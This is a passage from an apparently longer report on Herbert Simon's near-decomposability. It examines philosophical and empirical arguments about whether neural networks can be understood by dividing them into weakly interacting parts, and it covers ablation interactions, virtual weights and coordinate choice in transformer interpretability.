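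Fermentation lies further along the scale than it first appears to. Yeast converts sugar into alcohol through a chain of reactions that looks like a production line, but Bechtel points out in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that side reactions often link distant steps of such a pathway into cycles. In fermentation, an earlier step uses up a molecule called NAD+, and the last step regenerates it. If the last step stops, the earlier one soon runs out of NAD+ and stops too.

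Bechtel describes how researchers commonly discover such connections. They first assign a whole activity to one part, as Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. They then divide the activity among several parts, as Wernicke did with language in 1874, and often later find feedback between those parts. On this account, assuming that a system is decomposable can be a useful start even when the assumption is false, because its failures show researchers what to revise.

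### Divisions that do not line up

Anyone using the scale assumes they know what the parts are. Wimsatt (1974) questioned this assumption in *Complexity and Organization*. Biologists can divide an organism by anatomy, chemistry or function, and the resulting boundaries may not coincide. Wimsatt called a system descriptively complex when the boundaries from different divisions do not coincide, and interactionally complex when parts from different divisions also interact strongly.

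*Parts as proxies* (2014) gives the example of the fight-or-flight response, which seems to be spread through the organism. Dividing the body into organs splits the response across many of them, while dividing it by function puts the heart in several groups. The biologist Richard Levins thought that evolution makes such cases common. He distinguished systems that could be assembled from separate components from those whose subsystems evolved together and are "not even obviously separable". Wimsatt concludes that evolved systems may need several complementary divisions.

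Near-decomposability is therefore a property of a system under a particular division, and even the four-cubicle building lacks it if one pairs the cubicles wrongly. Strong interactions between groups show only that those groups are not nearly independent, and other groups might be. A neural network can be divided into groups of layers, neurons or features, and the boundaries from one choice need not match those from another.

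### Changing one mechanism at a time

Philosophers of causation use "modularity" in another sense, associated with James Woodward. A system is modular in this sense if you can change one of its mechanisms without changing the others. *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* explains that Simon's work on causation rested on a related idea. He derived the order of causes and effects from facts about which sets of variables have autonomous mechanisms. In one of his examples, rainfall and the number of acres planted determine how much wheat grows. A farmer can plant more acres without changing the rainfall, at least over a few years. Over a century, agriculture affects the climate, so this independence depends on the time scale, as the independence of rooms does.

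Causal modularity can exist without near-decomposability. If ε is 1, the four-cubicle building has no distinct rooms, but a builder can still insulate the wall between cubicles 1 and 3 without changing any other exchange rate. Near-decomposability can also exist without causal modularity. In a building with well-insulated rooms of three cubicles, the partitions in each room might share a fixed amount of padding, so that thickening one makes another thinner. The rooms are then nearly independent, but a builder can't change one partition without changing another.

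White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, argues that biochemists need something close to causal modularity when they study the steps of a pathway in isolation and use the results to explain the whole. This condition, which he calls causal law modularity, requires each step to obey the same local causal law inside the pathway as outside it. In his view, Bechtel and Richardson were wrong to measure pathways against near-decomposability, and they overstated the trouble that feedback causes. A biochemist who knows the law of every reaction and can calculate with all of them together may still be able to explain the pathway despite the loop through NAD+. White still doubts that studying steps in isolation is often justified, because the laws of pathways depend heavily on context.

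Causal modularity lets an investigator study mechanisms separately, but predicting the whole still requires combining them all. A neural network's weights are causally modular because anyone can edit one without altering the rest, even if every neuron affects every output. The network's features are not necessarily modular in this way, because changing one weight between neurons that each represent several features changes many connections between features at once.

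The properties differ in what they would allow an investigator to leave out:

| Property | What it requires | What an investigator could ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchy** | Subsystems made of subsystems | Nothing, without further evidence about interactions |
| **Structural modularity** | Stronger connections within groups than between them | Little, unless the difference is large |
| **Functional modularity** | Damage to one group impairs one task and spares others | Groups whose loss spares the task, when looking for the parts it needs |
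| **Sparsity** | Few strong links in total | Most pairs of parts, when listing interactions |
| **Near-decomposability** | Weak total influence between groups, compared with that within them | Other groups in the short run, and their internal details in the long run |
| **Causal modularity** | Each mechanism can change without altering the others | Other mechanisms when studying one, but not when predicting the whole |

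## From weak coupling to understanding: the argument and its premises

Simon moved from weak coupling to understanding in little more than a page. He did not number his premises, but his argument has roughly four steps:

1. An investigator can keep track of only a limited number of interactions.
2. In a nearly decomposable system, the investigator can study the inside of one part while holding the others fixed, and the parts affect one another only through aggregates.
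3. A description that keeps the insides of the parts and the aggregates, and drops everything else, is therefore short and loses little.
4. Without this structure, an adequate description would exceed the investigator's memory and powers of computation.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that near-decomposability is enough for understanding. Premise 4 adds that understanding is impossible without it. Simon offered this last claim only as a conjecture.

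### What weak coupling saves

A building with 1,000 cubicles in 100 rooms of ten has 499,500 heat exchange rates, one for each pair of cubicles. If the building is nearly decomposable, an investigator needs only the 45 rates inside each room, 4,500 in all, and one rate for each of the 4,950 pairs of rooms. The total is 9,450, less than 2 per cent of the full list. While studying one room, the investigator has to consider only the 45 rates inside it.

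The saving is greater when the effect of one part depends on the states of others. Suppose a researcher can switch each of 20 parts of a network on or off, and the output may depend on any combination. A full account covers 2²⁰ settings, a little over a million. If the parts instead form four groups of five, and each group affects the rest only through one on-off signal, the researcher needs to cover 32 settings for each group and 16 combinations of signals, or 144 in total.

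In Simon's examples, a chemist can study how two large molecules interact without following every pair of atomic nuclei, and we can study the relations between two nations without studying every pair of citizens. The physicist Walter Elsasser had objected that, given enough time, the microscopic details of protein molecules would influence a living cell "at all levels". Simon replied that the details that control an organism's slow development can be separated from those that control its faster metabolism.

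That reply relies on weak influences staying weak. They do in the heated building, because every temperature difference shrinks. But in a system that amplifies disturbances, an outside influence that starts at one thousandth the size of the thing it disturbs, and doubles at every step, is about as large as that thing after ten steps. Premise 3 therefore needs the further condition that the system does not amplify what the description leaves out.

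### Sixty-four symbols in thirty-five

To show that a complex object can have a simple description, Simon used this array of 64 letters:

```
A B M N R S H I
C D O P T U J K
M N A B H I R S
O P C D J K T U
R S H I A B M N
T U J K C D O P
H I R S M N A B
J K T U O P C D
```

The block with AB above CD occurs four times, so he called it *a*. He also used *m* for MN above OP, *r* for RS above TU, and *h* for HI above JK. The top left quarter of the array is then *am* above *ma*, which he called *w*, and the top right quarter is *rh* above *hr*, which he called *x*. The whole array is *wx* above *xw*. Each of the seven definitions uses one symbol for the name and four for the contents, so the description takes 35 symbols instead of 64. An array without such redundancy would have no description shorter than itself.

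The array is hierarchic, but its parts don't interact. Its description is short because the same blocks recur, and Simon listed this kind of repetition separately from near-decomposability as a source of redundancy. Repetition can also make a densely coupled system easy to describe. If each of 1,000 cubicles exchanges heat with every other at a rate of 1, that single rule describes all 499,500 links. The links are equally strong, so they don't divide the cubicles into rooms. The behaviour is just as simple, since every cubicle approaches the building's average temperature at a rate of 1,000. Premise 4 is therefore false as stated, because a system can lack weakly linked groups and still have a short and useful description.

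### Whether the world is hierarchic or only looks it

Simon left open whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it appears hierarchic because they fail to notice and understand whatever is not. He thought the first explanation was at least half the truth, since complex things evolve more readily from stable parts, but he allowed that it might not be the whole truth.

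One of Simon's own observations suggests that some of the hierarchy people see in an object comes from the observer. The psychologist George Miller had found that people who draw a face start with its outline, then add the eyes, nose and mouth, and only then the pupils and lashes. Simon inferred that they store the face in memory like a topical outline. Such an outline can record where the eyes are relative to the mouth, and the details within an eye, but not how an eyelid lines up with a corner of the lips. People would tend to lose these relations between details of different parts even if an object had many of them.

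*Emergence in the brain, Part I* (2023) says that neuroscientists prefer problems that involve nearly decomposable systems, and calls this preference "Herbert Simon's dictum". It lists brain imaging and the study of patients with brain damage among the methods that assume near-decomposability. If researchers favour problems of this kind, their successes are poor evidence of how common nearly decomposable systems are. Published circuits in neural networks are poor evidence for the same reason. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are well understood partly because their connections turned out to be orderly, and researchers are less likely to write up a neuron they could not explain.

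Simon's question may have no answer for the world at large, because nobody can list the interactions that have escaped notice. It is better to ask it about a trained network, because the file of weights includes the connections that nobody understands. A researcher can therefore draw parts at random and measure how strongly they interact.

### Densely coupled systems that people understand

Several well-understood systems look like counterexamples to premise 4. The simplest has two quantities, *x* and *y*. At each step, the new *x* is 0.5*x* + 0.4*y* and the new *y* is 0.4*x* + 0.5*y*, so each depends on the other almost as much as on itself. But their sum and difference evolve independently, with the sum shrinking to 0.9 of its previous value at each step and the difference to 0.1. If *x* starts at 10 and *y* at 0, the sum after three steps is 7.29 and the difference is 0.01, which gives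 3.65 for *x* and 3.64 for *y*. The sum and difference correspond to the system's eigenvectors, the patterns that keep their shape over time. Every building in which heat flows equally well in both directions has a full set of eigenvectors, however densely its cubicles are linked.

A gas is another case. A litre of ordinary air holds more than 10²² molecules, each colliding with others billions of times a second. Nobody can follow them all, yet a physicist can predict the pressure accurately from the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. The prediction works because, with so many molecules, individual deviations from the average almost entirely cancel out.

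The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is closer to the networks this report is about. Each neuron has the value +1 or −1 and is connected to all the others. The network stores a pattern by giving each pair of neurons a positive weight if their values in the pattern are equal and a negative weight if they are opposite. A neuron updates by adding up the other neurons' values, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and taking the sign of the total. Hopfield defined the network's energy as minus the sum, over all pairs, of the weight times the two neurons' values. No update can raise this energy, so the network must eventually settle in a state where no single update can lower it.

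Suppose four neurons store the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1, with weights of 1 and −1. In that state all six pairs agree with their weights, and the energy is −6. Flipping the last neuron to +1 makes three of the pairs disagree, which raises the energy to 0. The total input to the flipped neuron is −3, which turns it back to −1 and restores the pattern. Every connection in this network is equally strong, so it has no modules, but the energy function explains why it recovers a damaged memory.

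A defender of Simon can reply that each of these systems is decomposable in other variables. The sum and the difference of *x* and *y* do not interact. The energy of a Hopfield network can be written as a sum with one term for each stored pattern, where each term depends only on how closely the current state matches that pattern. Simon himself counted cases like the gas as examples of his theory. He pointed out that the thermodynamics of irreversible processes assumes equilibrium at the small scale and disequilibrium at the large scale, as in the building once each room has settled. He also held that "recoding" can expose hidden redundancy. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 becomes simpler to describe once someone notices that each number is the previous one plus 2.

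This reply risks making Simon's claim true by definition. If a system is deterministic and its past can be worked out from its present, we can describe it at every moment by the values its parts had at noon. Those values never change, so none affects any other, and the system counts as perfectly decomposable however strongly its parts interact. But this description is useless, because anyone who could work out the noon values from the present ones would already have solved the system.

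The claim has content only if it limits which variables are allowed. The new variables have to be easy to compute from the original ones, and an investigator needs a way to find them without already knowing the answer. Their number also matters, because variables that do not interact can still make the description longer. In a building with 1,000 cubicles linked at random, the eigenvectors are 1,000 non-interacting patterns of 1,000 numbers each, so a million numbers replace 499,500 possible links.

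Under these limits, the sum and the difference qualify easily. The averages of a gas qualify for finding its pressure but not for predicting where one molecule will be in a minute. The stored patterns of a Hopfield network qualify while they are few and dissimilar, but if there are too many for the number of neurons, they interfere with one another and recall fails. Researchers can investigate whether a trained network has suitable variables by looking for coordinates in which its parts interact less.

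### Known parts and an unexplained whole

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could explain a system whose workings are already known. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. They had its complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any transistor while the chip started up one of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

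They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its stored values or sends output. One module does arithmetic, and others, called registers, hold numbers. The arithmetic module contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This is a hierarchy in Simon's sense, and engineering students learn it level by level.

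The neuroscience methods did not recover it. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. The transistors perform simple functions that are not specific to any game, but a careless researcher might have concluded from this result that one was specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though the five that Jonas and Kording showed had no direct role in setting it. They also averaged activity over regions of the chip and tested whether activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

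They found that most pairs of transistors were barely correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly to predict how many would switch on together. A researcher who checks only pairs can thus conclude that a system's parts are nearly independent when they are not.

The experiment shows that someone who hasn't identified the right parts of a system may not understand it, even if it is an orderly hierarchy. It is weaker evidence against Simon than it may seem, because Jonas and Kording did not measure how strongly the chip's modules interact, and most of their analyses treated single transistors as the parts. They add that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated one operation instead of running a whole game. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that someone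 who knew the modules could describe each one and then use the wiring to assemble a description of the whole. Nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether a hierarchy would summarise it.

Cryptographic hash functions raise a different problem. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string, which programs use to check that nobody has altered the message. SHA-256, a common one, mixes the message into eight numbers in 64 rounds of additions, shifts and comparisons of bits. A programmer can learn every step in an afternoon. But changing one bit of the message changes about half of the 256 output bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones much faster than by running the steps.

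A hash function shows that a short and complete description does not always bring understanding. It is not a counterexample to the claim that weak coupling is sufficient for understanding, because it is not nearly decomposable. Its designers wanted every bit of the output to depend on every bit of the message. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a similar point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that understanding is closely related to compression, but note that zipping data does not generally make it easier to understand.

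The hash function becomes a real counterexample if two computers each compute hashes and occasionally exchange a signal. The pair is nearly decomposable, so someone studying one computer can almost ignore the other, but neither computer's output is any easier to predict. Near-decomposability at one level moves the difficulty inside the parts, and it helps only if the parts are simple enough to understand or can themselves be decomposed, and so on down. A single split into weakly linked groups is therefore not enough for Simon's argument, which depends on the whole hierarchy.

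### Explanation without decomposition

The philosophers Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that not all good explanations in biology are mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation, as they define it, divides a system's activity into operations (decomposition) and assigns each operation to a part (localisation). They claim that systems neuroscience contains explanations that do neither. These explain, for example, cognitive capacities or disorders such as schizophrenia by the shape of the whole network and how it changes over time.

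Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Rathkopf, who uses examples from outside the brain. In a "small-world" network, two nodes that share a neighbour are often neighbours themselves, but a short path connects almost any two nodes. Researchers have used this property to explain how fast diseases spread. Another measure, the proportion of shortest paths that run through a given node, helps to explain traffic. Rathkopf holds that such systems are far from nearly decomposable, and that measures of the whole pattern of connections explain things that a list of separate parts could not.

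These are genuine explanations, and like the averages of a gas, they count against the claim that all understanding requires decomposition. But they answer only a limited range of questions. An epidemiologist who knows that a network is a small world can predict that a disease will spread quickly, but needs to know who meets whom to predict whether vaccinating a particular nurse would protect a particular ward.

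Burnston replies that complexity refutes only what he calls atomism, the idea that each part has its own function, which researchers can specify with little reference to the rest of the system. He proposes that a part's function may change with context, and that researchers can still decompose the system within each context. His examples come from brain areas that use rhythmic signals to serve several functions.

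How much this helps depends on the number of contexts. If a part does one thing during sleep and another during waking, two descriptions are enough, but if its function depends on whether each of ten other parts is active, there may be 1,024 contexts to describe, which brings back the problem that decomposition was supposed to solve. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, raises a related dilemma for defenders of mechanistic explanation. If they insist on decomposition and localisation, many biological systems are exceptions, and if they give these up, their view risks becoming trivial.

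### The case against taking AI models apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the argument from complexity to AI. They describe AI models as complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns of activity, just as meteorologists do instead of tracing every molecule in the atmosphere.

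Their main argument is that if an advanced model could be explained briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. Its weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or roughly a paragraph. They add that any compression will drop the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

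The argument about size assumes that a person must take in the explanation all at once, but a hierarchy like Simon's lets a reader take in only the part they need. Suppose each page of an explanation describes how ten parts combine, and each part that can be divided further has its own page. Nine levels of pages cover a billion elementary parts, and a reader who wants to know about one of them reads nine pages. This works only if the reader can ignore the pages on other branches, which requires near-decomposability at every level. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a model cannot be reduced to a paragraph, but whether it can be explained page by page depends on how strongly its parts interact.

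They also appeal to the field's track record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved too. We would expect this if an explanation had left out interactions that mattered. Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, and infer that researchers learn little from individual components compared with the organisation between them. But the result could equally mean that the layers depend on one another only weakly, or that some layers stand in for others and so conceal a strong interaction.

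Before Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook had answered several of these objections in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They agree that nobody could inspect the language model GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, but they argue that the effective complexity is much lower because researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur many times. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 and the neurons that feed them use more than 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers who studied them could describe the algorithm in a few sentences. If the right concepts for a network are missing, scientists can invent them, as they have for living things. Kästner and Crook also think networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment they like.

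The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of a program's components would be enough when the components are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza (2026) similarly replies in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that researchers can choose larger or more meaningful units, such as circuits or patterns of activation.

Kästner and Crook, however, give an example in which studying a network's parts revealed an unusual case. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, will classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on it. They argue that ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and makes it possible to predict others like it. One such success does not establish that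 the method finds most unusual cases, and an explanation that leaves out weak interactions could still miss a failure that only those interactions cause.

None of these replies shows that trained networks are nearly decomposable. Recurring patterns allow a shorter description of a network, as they did for Simon's array, and well-chosen units make its parts easier to name. Researchers still have to show that what they learn about one circuit remains true when the rest of the network is active. Kästner and Crook's strongest case, the curve detectors, covers only the early layers of one image classifier.

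### Whether machines could relax the first premise

This argument assumes an investigator with human limits. Rabiza describes a study in which researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features and had another language model write a short description of each. They checked descriptions by having a model use them to predict when the features would be active. Automating the work in this way can let researchers study far more parts than they could examine by hand.

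How far automation would relax premise 1 depends on how the parts interact. If only pairs of parts interact, the number of interactions grows with the square of the number of parts, so an automated researcher with a million times a human's capacity could handle a system with a thousand times as many parts. If the effect of every part may depend on the state of all the others, each additional part doubles the number of cases, and the same researcher could handle only about 20 more parts than a human. Automation therefore helps greatly with large, fairly orderly systems but hardly at all with systems in which everything depends on everything else.

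If an automated researcher produces an account too intricate for people to follow, they must either trust it or ask for a summary that is itself simple enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless the general algorithms that networks learn are understandable to humans. They conjecture that these algorithms are understandable, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. An automated researcher could make progress even where the principle is false, but people who relied on its conclusions would be accepting them without understanding them, like someone who runs a hash function and accepts the result.

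### The claim that survives

Simon's claim about understanding does not hold for all systems. People understand some densely coupled systems by finding repeated structure, taking averages or tracking a quantity such as energy. They can also fail to understand a weakly coupled system if they don't know what its parts are or can't understand each part on its own.

A narrower claim holds up. An investigator can combine separate studies of a system's parts to predict what the system will do, including when someone changes one of the parts, only if the influences those studies leave out have a small total effect, or one that a few aggregates can capture. The parts may be defined in new variables if the investigator can find these and calculate them with little computation. Each part must also be simple enough to understand, or divisible into smaller parts that meet the same conditions. The total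 effect of the omitted influences must be smaller when the investigator needs to rule out a rare failure than when the goal is to predict average accuracy.

An experiment could refute this version. An investigator can study two parts of a network separately, predict what will happen when both are changed at once, and compare the prediction with the result. For parts A and B in the opening example, the prediction would have been 35 points too high.

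## What counts as a part and an interaction in a trained network

Before trying that experiment, an investigator has to decide what the network's parts are, how to measure the interaction between them, and which inputs to test. In Herbert Simon's building, the walls mark out the cubicles, and each wall has a rate of heat exchange. Network researchers often leave their choices unstated. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists some assumptions that guide interpretability research but are not always explicit, including that circuits sit in particular components of a model and that complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones.

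### Candidate parts

The obvious parts are the ones in the network's design. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feedforward block, which consists of neurons. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) doubt that neurons, heads or layers are the right units. Single heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations may spread over more than one layer.

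A part can also be a direction in activation space. Researchers find these directions with sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second network to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The approximation loses some information. When researchers replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with an approximation built from a list of 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A test that used only these directions would miss any interactions carried by the lost information.

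Sharkey and colleagues also object that activations are what the network's mechanisms work on, not the mechanisms themselves. The mechanisms are in the weights, so one could divide the weights instead. A weight of 0.7 might be the sum of 0.5 from one mechanism's parameter component and 0.2 from another's.

A poor division of a network into parts is hard to repair later. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that researchers can describe every part of a badly divided network perfectly and still not explain the whole.

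### Measures of interaction

Suppose that removing part A from a network lowers accuracy by 1 point, removing B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 10. If the two effects added up, removing both would lower accuracy by 3 points, so the interaction is the other 7 points. The general formula for the interaction is Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B), where Δ is the drop in performance after a removal. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies this formula to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reports a substantial interaction between an attention head and a feedforward block in each of three cases, which is too few to show how common such interactions are.

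The interaction can also be negative. In the invented example from the first section, a photograph with wheels at 0.9 and windows at 0.8 gave the car neuron a value of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Removing the wheel neuron leaves 0.8 − 1, which the ReLU turns into zero, and removing the window neuron also leaves zero. Each removal lowers the car neuron's value by 0.7, but so does removing both, so the interaction is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.7. The wheel and window neurons interact, even though they have no connection to each other, because the car neuron's value falls to zero when either is removed. Without the ReLU, the removals would lower it by 0.9, 0.8 and 1.7, and the interaction would be zero.

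A negative interaction also appears when one part relays another's signal. If A affects the output only through B, then removing A, removing B and removing both might all lose the same signal. This case is the closest to Simon's exchange rates, which describe how strongly one cubicle affects another. Strong positive and negative interactions can cancel to zero when added together, so a researcher should add their absolute values instead.

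Measuring every pair this way takes many runs of the network, so researchers often look at the weights instead. Most parts of a transformer connect only through the residual stream, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how to compute a single "virtual weight" between two of them. If part A adds 2 and 1 to two places in the stream, and part B multiplies the values in those places by 0.5 and −1, the virtual weight from A to B is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A has no direct effect on B, even though both have sizeable weights connecting them to the stream.

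Large virtual weights can be just as misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and computed the virtual weights between its parts. The largest virtual weight from the text fragment "IN" to a possible next fragment favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight affects the model's predictions about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effect is 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect. A network could therefore look densely coupled in its weights when only a small fraction of the connections matter much. Removing the least influential 70 per cent of all virtual weights made the model's predictions only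 slightly worse. The model is tiny, but Turner and colleagues chose it because its weights can be measured more accurately than those of a large model.

Another problem with scores based on raw weight size is that, in networks with ReLUs, they can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. If you multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron, and its bias, by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the network computes exactly the same outputs.

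Gradients take the input into account. The gradient of B with respect to A is the rate at which B changes when A changes slightly. But the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. For the photograph of a bicycle, where the sum inside the car neuron was −0.1, raising the window neuron slightly doesn't change the car neuron, so the gradient is zero. Yet raising the window neuron to 0.8 raises the car neuron to 0.7.

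Ablation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the score and on what replaces the missing part. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 80 per cent, removing A or B alone lowers this to 40, and removing both lowers it to 20. In percentage points, removing both causes a drop of 60, which is 20 less than the sum of the two separate drops, so the interaction is −20. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction is zero, because each removal halves the probability whether or not the other part is present.

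Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* how much the replacement can matter. They studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The score is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When they replaced one attention head's activity with its activity on a sentence with three different names, the score fell by only 0.29. When they instead put the head's original activity into a run on the three-name sentence, the score rose by 2.58. The same head seems minor or very important depending on what the rest of the network is processing, and the difference between the two effects, about −2.28, is its interaction with the rest.

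They also proved that the size of this interaction depends on how much the change of sentence alters the head's output, how much it alters everything that bypasses the head, and how curved the later computation is. If everything after the head is linear, the interaction is zero.

### The choice of coordinates

When the parts are directions, whether a layer looks decomposable also depends on which directions one chooses. For example, a layer that multiplies one channel by 2 and another by 0.5 has a matrix with 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is completely decomposable. The same layer can be described in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, which are the sum and the difference of the two channels, each divided by √2. Both diagonal entries are then (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and both off-diagonal entries are (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The two coordinates now seem strongly coupled, although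 the layer computes the same function.

Conversely, the matrix of any single linear layer is diagonal in some choice of input and output coordinates, so here too something has to limit the choice of coordinates.

In a neural network, the nonlinear function makes the neurons special coordinates, because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the two channels carry 1 and −1. A ReLU on each channel gives 1 and 0. In the rotated coordinates, the same signal is 0 and 1.41, and a ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged. Converting back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so one cannot rotate the neurons and keep the same network. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), this makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. That is not guaranteed, since the InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cat faces and cars.

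The residual stream has no such function acting on it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common design in which five weight matrices in each layer read from the stream and two write to it. Rotating the stream and adjusting all of these matrices to match can leave the model's function unchanged. *ARO* (2026) explains that this works with RMSNorm, which rescales the stream by its overall size, because a rotation doesn't change that size. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) adds that other common components, such as added constants and a different rescaling step called LayerNorm, restrict this freedom to rotate the stream.

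The residual stream's individual coordinates stand out in practice, although in principle they should have little or no special meaning. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training procedure that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. Such coordinates may therefore reflect the training procedure more than how the network divides up its computation.

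A researcher who finds strong coupling between coordinates of the stream therefore learns little about whether the network is nearly decomposable. Removing an attention head's whole output avoids the problem, because the result is the same in any coordinates. Several methods instead search for coordinates with weak coupling.

### Where the building is a poor model

Simon's short run and long run are periods of time, but a transformer computes each prediction in one pass through its layers. Each layer has its own weights and runs once, so no fixed matrix multiplies the state repeatedly, and nothing settles into equilibrium. The gap between eigenvalues that separated the building's fast and slow changes therefore has no direct counterpart in a transformer.

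Both of Simon's propositions can still be tested without measuring time. To test short-run independence, a researcher can hold everything outside a group at its average activity and check whether the group still computes nearly the same thing. To test dependence on aggregates, the researcher can replace the group's output with a short summary and check whether the rest of the network behaves as before. Suppose 200 neurons identify which of ten languages a text is in, and the rest of the network uses only the answer. Replacing their exact activity with their average pattern for the text's language should then change almost nothing downstream.

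Interactions in a network also vary with the input, whereas the exchange rate between two cubicles is the same at every temperature. The wheel and window neurons interact in a photograph of a car but not in one of an empty sky. An average over inputs can hide this variation. If two groups interact by 20 points on one input in 1,000 and not at all on the rest, their average interaction is 0.02 points, the same as for two groups that interact by 0.02 points on every input. But only the first pair could cause a rare failure. Researchers may miss even rarer interactions entirely, since a random sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one that occurs once in a million inputs.

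The choice of inputs can make interactions in the same model appear or nearly vanish. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much replacing each one hurt performance, and again by how much restoring it helped. The two rankings would be the same if the heads did not interact. When the two sentences in a pair differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when the second sentence had three different names. A researcher who used only closely matched sentences could therefore conclude that the heads act almost independently.

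Whether components interact also depends on the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from programs. Researchers use such networks to check their methods. In 99 of them, no component interacted measurably with what bypassed it. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. These networks show that a transformer can be free of such interactions, but a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will work on a trained model.

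The remaining difference is the residual stream, which links every block to every later one, much as consumption links most sectors of Simon's economy. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with two blocks each, so the stream connects 276 pairs of blocks. The rooms that shared a corridor were nearly independent once someone knew the corridor's temperature. Similarly, someone who knows a transformer's complete stream after layer 6, for every word so far, can compute everything that follows without looking at the first six layers. But this fact is useless here because it holds for any transformer of this design, however tangled its computation, since the stream carries everything that the later layers receive.

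It is more informative to measure how much of the residual stream two groups use to affect each other. If one group influences another through three directions out of several hundred, an investigator can follow three numbers and ignore the rest. Knowing that all the influence passes through the stream saves no work if the group uses most of those directions. *Talking Heads* reported small channels between layers, which is encouraging, but it covered only two models.

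### More than one correct division

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as carving a network "at its joints", which suggests that there is one right way to divide it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues against this assumption of a "One True Decomposition". For example, sparse dictionary learning yields more or fewer features depending on the settings, and researchers tend to treat this as a defect because they expect a single correct list. But biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. On this view, a division is good if it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different purposes may call for different divisions.

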